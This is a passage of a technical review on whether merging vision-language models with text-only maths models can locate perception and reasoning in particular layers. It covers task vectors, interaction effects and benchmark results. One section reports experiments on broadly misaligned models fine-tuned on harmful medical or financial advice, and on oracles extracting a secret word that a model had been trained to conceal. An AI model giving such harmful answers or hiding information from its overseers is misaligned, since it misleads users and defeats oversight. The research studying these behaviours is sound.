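# Model merging as an interpretability tool: locating perception and reasoning in vision-language models

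## Vision-language models, weight differences and merging

Model merging builds a new neural network by averaging, adding or copying the weights of existing ones (the numbers that training adjusts), with no further training. Engineers merge models to combine their skills with little computation. Some researchers also use merging to locate abilities within a network, because if a merged model gains or loses an ability, the weights that went into it may show where that ability lies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, applied this idea to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They merged these models with text-only models trained for mathematics, and concluded that perception sits mainly in the early layers of the network and reasoning in the middle and late ones. Whether a merge can support such a conclusion depends on what it changes,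 and therefore on how vision-language models are built.

### The path of an image

A vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language backbone. The encoder divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The projector, often a linear map or a very small network, converts those vectors to the length that the language model uses for words. The backbone is an ordinary language model that does the remaining processing.

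One example is Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its encoder has about 417 million weights and cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 vectors, which the projector turns into 256 visual tokens. A token is one position in the model's input; in text, it is a word or part of a word. The 4-billion-weight version then passes the visual tokens through 34 layers.

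A tokenizer splits the question into pieces, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The model then joins the image and text vectors end to end, and the backbone processes them as a single sequence (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026, *LatentLens*). *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a Llama-based model in which the visual tokens come first and a mask prevents each token from using information from later ones, so the question tokens can draw on the image tokens but not the reverse.

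Every layer of the backbone contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer, leaving out its normalisation steps, as

h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP processes each position separately, transforming what attention has gathered there and often supplying stored facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between routing across tokens and processing within one. When a model answers a question about a bar chart, only attention can carry information about a bar's height from its patch to the position where the answer forms. Each layer adds to a running total rather than starting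 afresh, which is one reason to expect that a network might still work after merging exchanges a single layer.

Assigning perception to the encoder and reasoning to the backbone is too simple. Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with the vectors that the same language models produce for words in nearly three million image captions. Another AI model judged that 68% of visual tokens had a recognisable verbal match, averaged over 15 vision-language models and the layers studied. Visual tokens entering the first layer most resembled text vectors from around layers 8 to 16. For nine of the models, the group had trained only the projector and left the backbone frozen. These models still wrote passable captions, scoring 6.0 out of 10 on average, against 8.5 for the off-the-shelf model Qwen2-VL. So a good part of perception happens before the backbone or uses weights that the backbone already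 had.

### Fine-tuning and the task vector

The backbone normally starts as a trained text-only model, called the ancestor model. Fine-tuning means training a model further on narrower data. According to *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), vision-language models are usually fine-tuned in two stages. The first stage trains only the projector, and the second trains the projector and the language model together, so the backbone's weights diverge from the ancestor's only in the second stage. Someone else may have fine-tuned the same ancestor on written solutions to mathematics problems, and that text-only model can then serve as a donor model.

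Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the change a name. A task vector is the difference, weight by weight, between a fine-tuned model and its ancestor:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − ancestor weights

The weight difference has one entry for every weight in the model. To apply it, one multiplies it by a number called the merging coefficient and adds the result to the ancestor. A coefficient of 1 rebuilds the fine-tuned model, 0 leaves the ancestor unchanged, and a negative number moves the weights in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues tried negative coefficients on an image classifier with eight fine-tuning tasks. Average accuracy on the target task fell by 45.8 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general classification test used as a control, fell by 2.6. A random vector of the same size in every layer lowered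 accuracy on the target tasks by only about 4 points, so the effect comes from the direction of the change and not from its size alone.

The name "vision task vector" is imprecise, however. The vector contains everything that changed in the second training stage, including whatever helps with images, habits of answering, and any damage to older skills. It also doesn't contain all of a model's visual ability. In the nine frozen-backbone models of Krojer and colleagues, the vision task vector is exactly zero, but the models can still describe pictures.

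### From averaging to swapping layers

Weight averaging is an old way to stabilize training, and early versions combined snapshots from a single training run. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) instead averaged separately fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model, all trained for the same task with different settings. An average of copies selected from 72 fine-tuned image classifiers reached 81.03% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.38% for the best single copy. Later that year, task arithmetic extended the method to copies trained for different tasks. Adding the task vectors of two image tasks produced one model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the two specialists' accuracy.

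In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) merged models by choosing the source of each layer according to its depth. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, on mathematics problems in English, and separately on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They built hybrids that took a few bottom layers, and usually one or two top layers, from the model tuned on one of these four languages, and the middle layers from the mathematics model. On mathematics problems in the four languages, the hybrids beat both parent models, and other ways of merging, by 10% on average.

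An earlier test had led them there. When they restored the first five and last two layers of the mathematics model to the ancestor's weights, the model kept its gain. Choosing which weights to restore by how much they had changed, regardless of position, worked far worse, because more than 70% of the weights had to keep their new values. But fine-tuning had left the first 16 layers of the mathematics model largely unchanged, so restoring five of them undid very little. The test therefore mainly shows where this particular training changed the model, and gives little evidence about which layers the model uses for arithmetic. The same caution applies to any experiment that restores a layer to its predecessor's weights.

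### Linear merging across kinds of model

Chen and colleagues took the additive route, with parents of different kinds. For the language backbone they compute

merged = ancestor + L × vision task vector + (1 − L) × reasoning task vector

where L lies between 0 and 1. In their main experiments L is 0.9, so the hybrid receives nine tenths of the vision change and one tenth of the reasoning change. They picked that value from 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 by accuracy on MathVista, one of the benchmarks on which they also report results, which gives the MathVista scores a slight head start over the rest.

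Take a single weight, with invented numbers. Say it is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.70 in the vision-language model and 0.30 in the donor. The vision task vector has the entry +0.20 at this place and the reasoning task vector has −0.20. The merged weight is

0.50 + 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.50 + 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.66

Computing 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 gives the same figure. Because the two coefficients add up to one, the ancestor cancels, and the formula is a weighted average of the vision-language model and the donor. A model family often has a plain release and an instruction-tuned one, and it may be unclear which of them a descendant came from. Under this formula, the choice of ancestor doesn't affect the hybrid.

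When the coefficients are free, the ancestor's weight stays in the sum. *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from this more general version. If both coefficients in the example had been 1, the two changes would have cancelled out, leaving the merged weight at the ancestor's value of 0.50.

### What the parents must share

Arithmetic on weights pairs them by position, so both language models need the same architecture, with the same number of layers and matrices of the same shape. They also need a common ancestor, even though its weights can drop out of the formula, because the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary. If the units inside an MLP are shuffled along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes exactly the same function. Nothing makes two networks trained from scratch use the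 same position for the same job, so averaging them would mix unrelated quantities. Descendants of one ancestor avoid this problem because they inherit its ordering.

Fine-tuned copies of the same model also tend to stay close enough together for their weights to be averaged. Wortsman and colleagues report that fine-tuned copies of a large model often appear to lie in a single basin of low error, a region of weight space where the points between two good models are also good models. A high learning rate can move a copy out of this basin. Ilharco and colleagues did all their arithmetic on models with the same starting weights, but noted that other work was beginning to relax this requirement.

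Merging two models fine-tuned from the same base model does not always produce a useful model. When Hu and colleagues added the task vectors of a vision-language model and a mathematics model, accuracy on the MathVerse benchmark fell from 11.3% to 9.8%. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the two task vectors, partly in size. If the mathematics vector is much larger, it dominates the sum. Published papers also do not always make clear whether the merged models share a base model. The list of model files in the appendix of Chen and colleagues pairs Idefics2, a vision-language model built on Mistral, with a donor model built on Llama 3. This may be a mistake in the list. If it is accurate, the merge violates the requirement of a shared base model, and its score is poor evidence about either of the original models.

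Merging leaves the vision encoder and the projector unchanged because a text-only donor has neither to average them with. It can therefore locate only the part of perception that depends on the backbone's weights. The projector also still produces vectors suited to the original backbone, but merging has slightly changed that backbone's weights. A loss of accuracy on image questions could come from this mismatch as well as from damage to perception in the backbone itself.

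### What a change in behaviour can show

A merge is an intervention in which the experimenter changes some weights, holds the others fixed and sees which answers change. This gives better evidence about causes than a correlation between a layer's activity and a task. But the claim that "reasoning is in the later layers" can mean at least three things.

If copying layers 15 to 25 from a donor into a vision-language model raises its mathematics score, those layers are sufficient to transfer the gain, given the rest of that model. If restoring the earlier weights of those layers in an already merged model removes the gain, the layers were necessary for it in that merged model. Neither experiment establishes the stronger claim that the original vision-language model computes its reasoning in those layers.

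A component can be sufficient to change a model's behaviour without being necessary for it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this point about activation patching, which replaces an internal state during one run with the state from another run and leaves the weights unchanged. If patching one component changes the behaviour, patching others might have worked just as well. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that a component can have one property without the other even in a very simple model. For example, a yes-or-no decision might be one unit on the "no" side because two components each contribute half a unit. Deleting either component leaves the decision half a unit on the "no" side, so neither is necessary. Yet replacing either one's contribution with a strong value from a "yes" run can move the decision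 by more than a unit and flip it. Deletion alone would therefore make both components look dispensable, while patching alone would make each look decisive.

Claiming where a computation happens requires still more evidence, because the claim concerns the unmodified model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that an intervention can succeed without confirming the proposed account of how that model works. This could happen with merges in several ways. Damaging a layer may ruin the answer even if the layer only passes on facts that earlier layers extracted. Donor weights may make a model write out more steps, which lets it use an ability it already had elsewhere in the network. Or the new layer may fit badly with the layers around it.

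### The benchmarks

Locating perception and reasoning also requires questions that distinguish the two. The merging studies rely on two benchmarks of math problems with pictures, both of which separate these abilities only roughly.

Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) built *MathVista* from 6,141 questions in 31 datasets and released the answers to only 1,000 of them. About 55% come from sources meant to test mathematics, including geometry problems, word problems with tables or drawings, puzzles and function plots. The other 45% come from general visual question answering, with charts, maps, documents, medical images and photographs. Chen and colleagues treat the general questions as testing mainly perception and recalled knowledge, and the mathematical questions as testing perception plus reasoning.

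The general half is a poor fit for that role because Lu and colleagues filtered it for questions that need mathematics. They searched for numerical answers and quantity words, then told three annotators to check the results and reject any question that involved only counting, reading or recognising numbers, which are the questions closest to pure perception. Some of the benchmark also does not need the picture, since GPT-4 scored 29.2% from text alone, compared with 49.9% for the best model with access to the images.

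Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MathVerse*, approached the problem differently. They took 2,612 problems in plane geometry, solid geometry and functions, and had annotators rewrite each in six versions that move information from the text into the diagram. They sort that information into descriptions of what the diagram plainly shows, implicit properties (that two lines are parallel, say) and essential conditions such as the size of an angle. Chen and colleagues report five of the versions:

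| Version | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Descriptions, implicit properties, essential conditions, question | Diagram |
| Text-lite | Implicit properties, essential conditions, question | Diagram |
| Vision-intensive | Essential conditions, question | Diagram |
| Vision-dominant | Implicit properties, question | Diagram with essential conditions marked on it |
| Vision-only | Almost nothing | Diagram with essential conditions, implicit properties and question |

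The sixth version, text-only, keeps the full text and drops the diagram. Chen and colleagues leave this version out and label the vision-intensive version "vision-integrated".

Because the underlying problem stays the same, a difference in accuracy between versions should mostly reflect how well a model extracts facts from the image, which makes MathVerse the more precise test of the two. But the versions do not form a steady progression, because the vision-dominant version restores the implicit properties that the vision-intensive one omits, and the vision-only version adds the separate task of reading printed text. Even the text-dominant version does not measure reasoning alone, because it still includes the diagram, which can lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that two of the models they tested, Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2, scored more than 5 points higher without the diagram.

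## When adding weight differences separates abilities

Using a merged model to locate abilities means assuming that the vision and reasoning task vectors each have their own effect, and that the merged model shows both effects without either changing the other. This is exactly true under one mathematical condition, which real fine-tuning only partly meets. The condition is hard to meet for questions that require both a picture and several steps of reasoning.

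### Linearisation

Linearisation means treating a network's output as if it changed in proportion to its weights. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x with weights θ, and θ₀ for the ancestor's weights. For a task vector τ, the approximation is

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with a small change in each weight. The dot product multiplies each entry of the task vector by the matching entry of the gradient and adds the results. If the approximation holds, adding two task vectors changes the output by the sum of their separate effects. Because the dot product is a sum over weights, it can also be split by layer. A merging experiment could then assign a definite share of the change to each task vector and each layer.

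Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether fine-tuning stays within the range where a linear approximation holds. They fine-tuned image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on eight tasks, then added the resulting task vectors to both the original network and a linearised copy. With all eight vectors added, the smallest classifier averaged 71.4% accuracy and its linearised copy 57.1%, compared with 48.4% for the ancestor. A large part of the gain therefore came from effects that the linear approximation leaves out.

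Additivity appears to hold better inside the network. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base model. At each layer, the averaged model's internal states were often close to the average of the two models' states. Later measurements suggest that the remaining difference can matter a good deal.

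### Weight disentanglement

Since linearity could not explain why task vectors add so well, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a different condition, weight disentanglement. Each task t has a task vector τₜ, a merging coefficient αₜ and its own set of inputs Dₜ. The network is weight disentangled if

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x is in Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets

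Under this condition, each task vector changes the outputs only on its own task's inputs, and its effect on them need not be linear. The group measured departures from the condition by counting how often the merged model predicted a different class from the model with only the relevant task vector. This disentanglement error was small near the ancestor and grew once the coefficients passed 1.

Pre-training seems to produce the property. When fine-tuned from random weights, the smallest network averaged 48.5% on single tasks, but adding the task vectors gave only 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network.

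Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, show that under linearisation, the condition for disentanglement is that one task's vector has a dot product of zero with the output gradient on every input of the other task. They prove that this holds if the two tasks rely on separate internal features, but concede that such separation is rare in practice. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* points out that linearisation does not guarantee disentanglement. A network's outputs could change in exact proportion to changes in its weights, and one task's vector could still alter the answers on another task.

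The definition is hard to apply to merges of vision and reasoning, mainly because it requires sets of inputs that do not overlap. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues state this requirement, and *DivMerge* (2025) repeats it. Photographs of cars and pictures of handwritten digits are separate sets, but a geometry question with a diagram belongs to both vision and reasoning, because the model must read an angle from the picture and then derive the answer in several steps.

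Weight disentanglement requires each task vector to affect only inputs from its own task. If a question that needs both diagram reading and reasoning counts as a vision input, the merged model must answer it exactly as it would without the donor, so the merge cannot help. If it counts as a reasoning input, the vision task vector must not affect the answer, even though that vector contains some of what the model learned about reading diagrams. If adding a donor raises accuracy on such questions, the model therefore already departs from weight disentanglement.

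Evidence about the internal states of merged models has the same gap. In *SE-Merging*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a merged classifier's internal states in the deeper layers were closest to those of the specialist for the task at hand. Every picture in that test came from one of eight tasks and so had a matching specialist, but no single specialist matches a question about a diagram.

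Even perfect disentanglement would help little in locating abilities in particular layers. It means that task vectors affect different inputs, but each vector could still change every layer of the backbone.

### A network with two weights

A network with two layers and one weight per layer can show what happens when the output for one input depends on both changes. Its output is w2 × w1 × input. Both weights start at 1, and the input is 1. Vision tuning raises w1 to 2, and reasoning tuning raises w2 to 3.

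| Model | w1 | w2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vision-tuned | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reasoning-tuned | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Merged | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Vision tuning alone adds 1 and reasoning tuning alone adds 2, which makes 3. Together they add 5. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = merged − vision-tuned − reasoning-tuned + ancestor = 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2

In the merged model, restoring only layer 1 lowers the output from 6 to 3, and restoring only layer 2 lowers it from 6 to 2. These drops of 3 and 4 total 7, although the merge added only 5. Each restoration removes the whole interaction between the layers, so adding the drops counts it twice.

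So adding layer 1's change to the ancestor raises the output by 1, but removing it from the merged model lowers the output by 3. The corresponding figures for layer 2 are 2 and 4. One could split the interaction equally, which credits the layers with 2 and 3. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. But the equal split is a convention the experimenter chooses, and choosing a different one would not change any of the four outputs. Localisation is also easier in this example than in a real merge, because each kind of tuning changes only one layer. In a real merge, both task vectors usually change every layer.

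The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. The example has no interaction on a logarithmic scale, because log 2 + log 3 = log 6. An interaction can also appear in benchmark accuracy when two abilities use separate weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model must read a diagram correctly and derive the answer correctly, and that each step succeeds independently half the time. Accuracy is then 25%. Raising success at reading to 80% gives 40% accuracy, raising success at derivation to 70% gives 35%, and doing both gives 56%. The separate gains of 15 and 10 points add up to 25, but the joint gain is 31. An interaction in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that perception and reasoning share weights.

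Smaller changes bring the network closer to additivity, because the interaction is the product of the two changes. With the coefficients from *Bring Reason to Vision*, 0.9 for vision and 0.1 for reasoning, w1 becomes 1.9, w2 becomes 1.2 and the merged output is 2.28. The interaction is only 0.18 out of a total gain of 1.28. However, a small donor coefficient does not make the interaction small relative to the donor's contribution. Here the donor adds 0.2 to the ancestor's output but 0.38 to the output of the model that already has the vision change, so the interaction nearly doubles the donor's apparent effect.

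Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, found the same dependence in trained networks. They fine-tuned CLIP classifiers on six tasks, added a fifth of one task's vector to the model tuned on another, and compared the actual change in outputs with a linear prediction. The cosine between predicted and actual change (1 means the same direction) averaged 0.95 when they took the gradient at the fine-tuned model that received the vector, but 0.12 when they took it at the ancestor.

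The gap comes mainly from the direction in which fine-tuning moved the receiving model, not the distance in weight space, since moving the same distance from that model in a random direction left the cosine at about 0.95. In two small language-model trials on Pythia-1.4B, the ancestor's gradient did better, with cosines of about 0.53, but the receiving model's gradient still reached 0.97 or more. A reasoning vector's effect therefore depends on the model it is added to, and an effect measured on the ancestor can't be assumed to hold in a vision-language model.

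### Interaction in language models

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, directly measured the interaction between task vectors in text-only models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They ran the ancestor, two models with one task vector each, and the merged model on the same prompts. They used the first three to predict the merged model's next-token scores, assuming that the effects of the two task vectors add. They then divided the difference between the predicted and actual scores by how far the merged model had moved from the ancestor.

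In a 1.5-billion-weight model, the ratio was 2.5% for code and mathematics and 8.5% for code and safety training. Replacing one vector with a random direction of the same length gave ratios of 0.1% to 0.5%. These percentages make the interactions look smaller than they are, because the group measured distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small difference. A ratio of 2.5% corresponds to an interaction about a sixth as large as the total shift.

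The result also depended on the prompt. The ratio for code and safety exceeded the ratio for code and mathematics by about 6 points on code prompts, but the two were nearly equal on mathematics prompts. Putting another set of code prompts into the instruction template used in training cut the difference from 6.9 points to 0.3. A merge that looks additive on one benchmark in one format may therefore not be additive on another benchmark or in another format. These figures cover only the first token of an answer, and a long derivation could behave differently.

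Where an interaction shows up need not be where it arises. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, applied the same four-way subtraction to the internal state entering each layer:

interaction at a layer = merged state − state with A − state with B + ancestor's state

Most of the interaction at a given layer (about 70% of the flow from one layer to the next) had come from earlier layers. It also grew by about 8% per layer in the late part of the network. When Zhu erased it at an early layer, the later layers rebuilt it to 99% of its size. Erasure had a lasting effect only near the output. A search for the layer with the largest interaction would therefore tend to find a late layer, even if the two changes had first interacted much earlier.

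Zhu also examined merges whose accuracy had collapsed. Removing the entire interaction between the task vectors repaired none of them, so the damage came from the vectors' separate effects. A poor merge therefore does not prove that two abilities compete for the same weights.

### Cosines near zero

Researchers often argue that vision and reasoning are separable because their task vectors are nearly orthogonal. They usually measure this with the cosine, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is zero when the vectors are at right angles. *Training-Free Reasoning and Reflection in MLLMs* (Wei and Chen, 2025), for instance, reports cosines close to zero in every layer and bases its merging formula on that result.

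But we should expect near-zero cosines between unrelated vectors. The cosine of two random vectors with d entries is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, a result that *Debiased Orthogonal Boundary-Driven Efficient Noise Mitigation* (2024) uses. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a range of ±0.036 at the 99.9% level for random pairs with 8,129 entries. For a layer with 100 million weights, the standard deviation is 0.0001, so a cosine of 0.01 would be a hundred standard deviations from zero even though it would look like zero on a graph.

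Low cosines can arise even between models that learned the same thing, so a low cosine alone does not show that two models learned different things. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each of 150 Wikipedia articles. An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and stores the change to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices, one of which starts out random. The mean cosine between adapters was 0.0066. The paper calculates that even identical training signals would give only about 0.0018, because different random starts lead to weight changes in different directions. Full fine-tuning has no such random factor, so the 0.0018 figure does not carry over directly to most vision and reasoning vectors.

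There is also a more basic problem, which the two-weight network already contains. Its task vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2). Their dot product is exactly zero, yet the interaction is 2, because the second layer multiplies whatever the first one produces. For small changes in any smooth network, the interaction is approximately

interaction ≈ τ_vision · H · τ_reasoning

where H, the Hessian, records how the effect of changing one weight depends on the value of another. In the example the entry linking the two weights is 1, and 1 × 1 × 2 gives the interaction exactly. *AdaRank* (2025) derives the same kind of term for the training loss of a merged model, though it found that first-order effects dominated the overall change in loss. Ordinary orthogonality leaves H out. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that the relevant angle depends on each task's data,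 and that the plain angle between weight changes is the right one only in a special case.

Experiments on whether orthogonality helps have mixed results. *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement* (2024) adjusted task vectors to lower the cosines between them while preserving each vector's own task, and the merged models improved as the cosines fell. Liu and colleagues also improved merges by encouraging orthogonal weight changes during training. But when Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) forced adapters to be strictly orthogonal in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, they did not get the separation of concepts they expected from earlier work. Hidekel and Raviv found that the cosine between two task vectors correlated at only 0.12 with the accuracy lost by combining them, while their own gradient-based forecast correlated at 0.75.

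These findings are compatible. Reducing overlap can improve merges by removing one source of damage. But two vectors with a cosine near zero may not act independently, and an argument about where abilities lie depends on that independence.

### Abilities that do not add

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) compared how trained and emergent abilities survive a merge. They call an ability emergent if it arises from fine-tuning that didn't target it. All their merges combine LoRA adapters on text models. Whether an emergent ability survived depended on what the other parent contained, and they describe three cases.

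Merging preserves an ability when both parents have it. One test merged a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice with one fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both had become broadly misaligned, meaning they also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Across the mixing weights tested, the merged models kept 83% to 96% of the misalignment expected from a weighted average of the parents. At an equal mix, the figure was 95% for Qwen2.5-14B and 92% for Llama-3.1-8B. Merging one of the misaligned models with a harmless adapter instead left 1% for Qwen and 0% for Llama.

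Merging cannot produce some abilities. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. One parent oracle had learned to classify these states, the other had learned to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third oracle had trained on both tasks together. The test of emergent ability was to extract a secret word that the model under study had learned to conceal. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, and neither parent exceeded 9.5%. The merged oracles scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, whatever the merging method or weighting. The best of them kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification ability but only 53% of its success rate at extracting secret words.

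Zhou and Rodolà then looked for the missing part in the weights. The best weighted sum of the two parents' changes reproduced 37% of the joint oracle's change in Qwen3-8B, measured by squared length, and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. Using a separate coefficient for each module raised these shares only to 40% and 33%. The parents' changes were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of 0.08 and 0.04, but this did not make the joint ability available.

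On Qwen3-8B, the part of the change that the parents could reproduce scored 9.7% on secret words. The remainder scored 0% by itself, but the two together scored 23.7%, 14 points more than the sum of their separate scores. Because of this large interaction, the remainder would seem useless if tested alone, but removing it from the joint oracle would suggest that it accounts for more than half of the ability.

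Reading a diagram to solve a problem could be an ability of this kind. A model trained on pictures and derivations together may learn something that neither a vision-language model nor a text-only donor has. If so, we can learn from a merge that fails to produce it what the parents lack, but little about which layers they use for the abilities they have.

In the remaining case, only one parent has the emergent ability, and merging weakens it faster than the ability that parent was trained on. Zhou and Rodolà mixed each of four misaligned adapters with a harmless one at seven different weights. With a 40% share of the harmless adapter, the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 37% of its harmful medical answers but only 10% of its broader misalignment. The trained behaviour survived significantly better than the emergent one in 22 of the 28 combinations, and the reverse never happened.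 Two AI judges from different developers scored the answers, and their scores largely matched.

The experiments did not include merges of full models, so the rates may not transfer to vision-language models. But the result shows that two abilities carried by the same task vector can fade at different speeds, even though the merging coefficient scales the whole vector by one number. If a hybrid loses its skill with diagrams before its skill with arithmetic, the diagram skill may simply be more fragile, wherever in the network the two skills lie.

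## Which tasks improve and which get worse after a merge

If perception and reasoning depend on different weights, adding a reasoning donor should raise scores on questions that need reasoning and hardly affect scores on questions that need only perception. Chen and colleagues report roughly this pattern. It is fairly clear in one of their three main vision-language models, but it could have several causes.

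### Mathematics against general questions

Two of the three models, LLaVA-NeXT (8 billion weights) and InternVL2 (76 billion), are based on Llama 3. The third, Idefics2 (8 billion), is based on Mistral. Most of the donors are text-only models trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Two of these, Dart-Uniform and Dart-Prop, differ in how strongly their training data favour hard problems. Other donors, such as Magpie and MAmmoTH-2, had broader training.

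The group tuned LLaVA's merging coefficient with Dart-Prop as the donor, then used the same value for every other donor. This gives Dart-Prop an advantage, just as tuning on MathVista favours that benchmark. The advantage is probably small because there were only three values to choose from, but many of the gains from merging are also small.

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after merging. The logic donor is a Llama 3 model that the group fine-tuned on written solutions to logic problems. MathVision is a set of competition problems with pictures.

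| Test | LLaVA | + Dart-Prop | + Dart-Uniform | + logic donor | InternVL2 | + Dart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, mathematics | 25.4 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 64.4 | 65.2 |
| MathVista, general | 51.7 | 48.7 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| MathVista, overall | 37.4 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| MathVerse, text-dominant | 25.9 | 30.7 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| MathVerse, text-lite | 20.8 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 25.0 | 47.5 | 48.1 |
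| MathVerse, vision-intensive | 21.1 | 25.5 | 25.4 | 26.4 | 44.8 | 46.3 |
| MathVerse, vision-dominant | 16.5 | 19.8 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 43.8 | 44.5 |
| MathVerse, vision-only | 16.0 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 25.3 | 28.6 |
| MathVision | 13.8 | 14.8 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 25.3 |

After the merge with Dart-Prop, LLaVA gained 3.5 points on the mathematical half of MathVista and lost 3.0 on the general half. On MathVerse it gained 4.8 points when most of the information was in the text, but only 1.4 when almost all of it was in the image. If a single ability produced all these scores, a merge should raise or lower them together. Since one half of MathVista rose while the other fell, the two halves must depend on at least two abilities, which the merge affected differently. Chen and colleagues identify these as reasoning and perception, then use experiments on single layers to locate each.

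The first step of this argument is sound, but the second needs more support. The general questions differ from the mathematical ones in topic, required knowledge and the length of a good answer, so a merge could affect the two groups differently without changing the model's perception.

Chen and colleagues also describe the effect on perception-dominant tasks as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the scores. On the 1,000 MathVista questions with public answers, Dart-Prop gained about 19 correct answers in mathematics and lost about 14 on general questions. The result was similar on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in six equal domains. The mathematics score rose from 30.0% to 33.6% while the overall score fell from 43.8% to 43.6%, which implies an average loss of about one point across the other five domains.

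The group marked all nine of the Dart-Prop gains that it tested as statistically significant, without naming the test. It did not test the general MathVista score. A loss of 14 answers out of about 460 could be chance, but all seven donors that the group merged into LLaVA lowered the general score, by between 0.6 and 3.0 points. The seven comparisons share one baseline, however, so a baseline that scored unusually high by chance would make every donor look harmful. *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection* (2026) independently found that merging often brings modest gains on MathVista's mathematics questions and losses on its general ones. In one of its examples, merging enabled a model to find the length of a side in an isosceles triangle. In another, the merged model could no longer tell whether a particular curve on a chart had the smallest area under it.

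On MathVerse, the gain in points shrinks as information moves into the image, but as a share of the starting score it hardly changes. With Dart-Prop, it is between 19% and 21% for the first four versions in the table, but 9% for the vision-only version. We would expect this pattern if a correct answer requires both reading the diagram and deriving the result, and the merge improved only the derivation. A model that misreads more diagrams has fewer chances to use a better derivation, so the same improvement adds fewer points. The smaller gains on the more visual versions therefore don't indicate that the merge damaged perception, except perhaps on the vision-only version, where the model must also read the question from the image.

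The paper's text overstates Dart-Prop's gain on text-dominant problems, giving it as 6 points, a relative improvement of 30%. The paper's table shows a gain of 4.8 points, or 19%, for Dart-Prop and 6.1 points, or 24%, for Dart-Uniform.

In InternVL2 the contrast on MathVerse reverses. The text-dominant score fell by 0.2 points and the vision-only score rose by 3.3, the largest gain this model made on any test in the paper. The vision-only problems contain almost no text, yet the donor had never processed an image. The general MathVista score also rose slightly. Chen and colleagues summarise the result as a gain of about one point on every benchmark and do not discuss the reversal. They also name the donor inconsistently, as Dart-Uniform in the results and as a version of Dart-Prop in the list of model files. Since Idefics2 and a fourth model, Qwen2-VL, gained little from most merges, the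 evidence for a contrast between mathematics and general questions comes mainly from LLaVA.

### Longer answers

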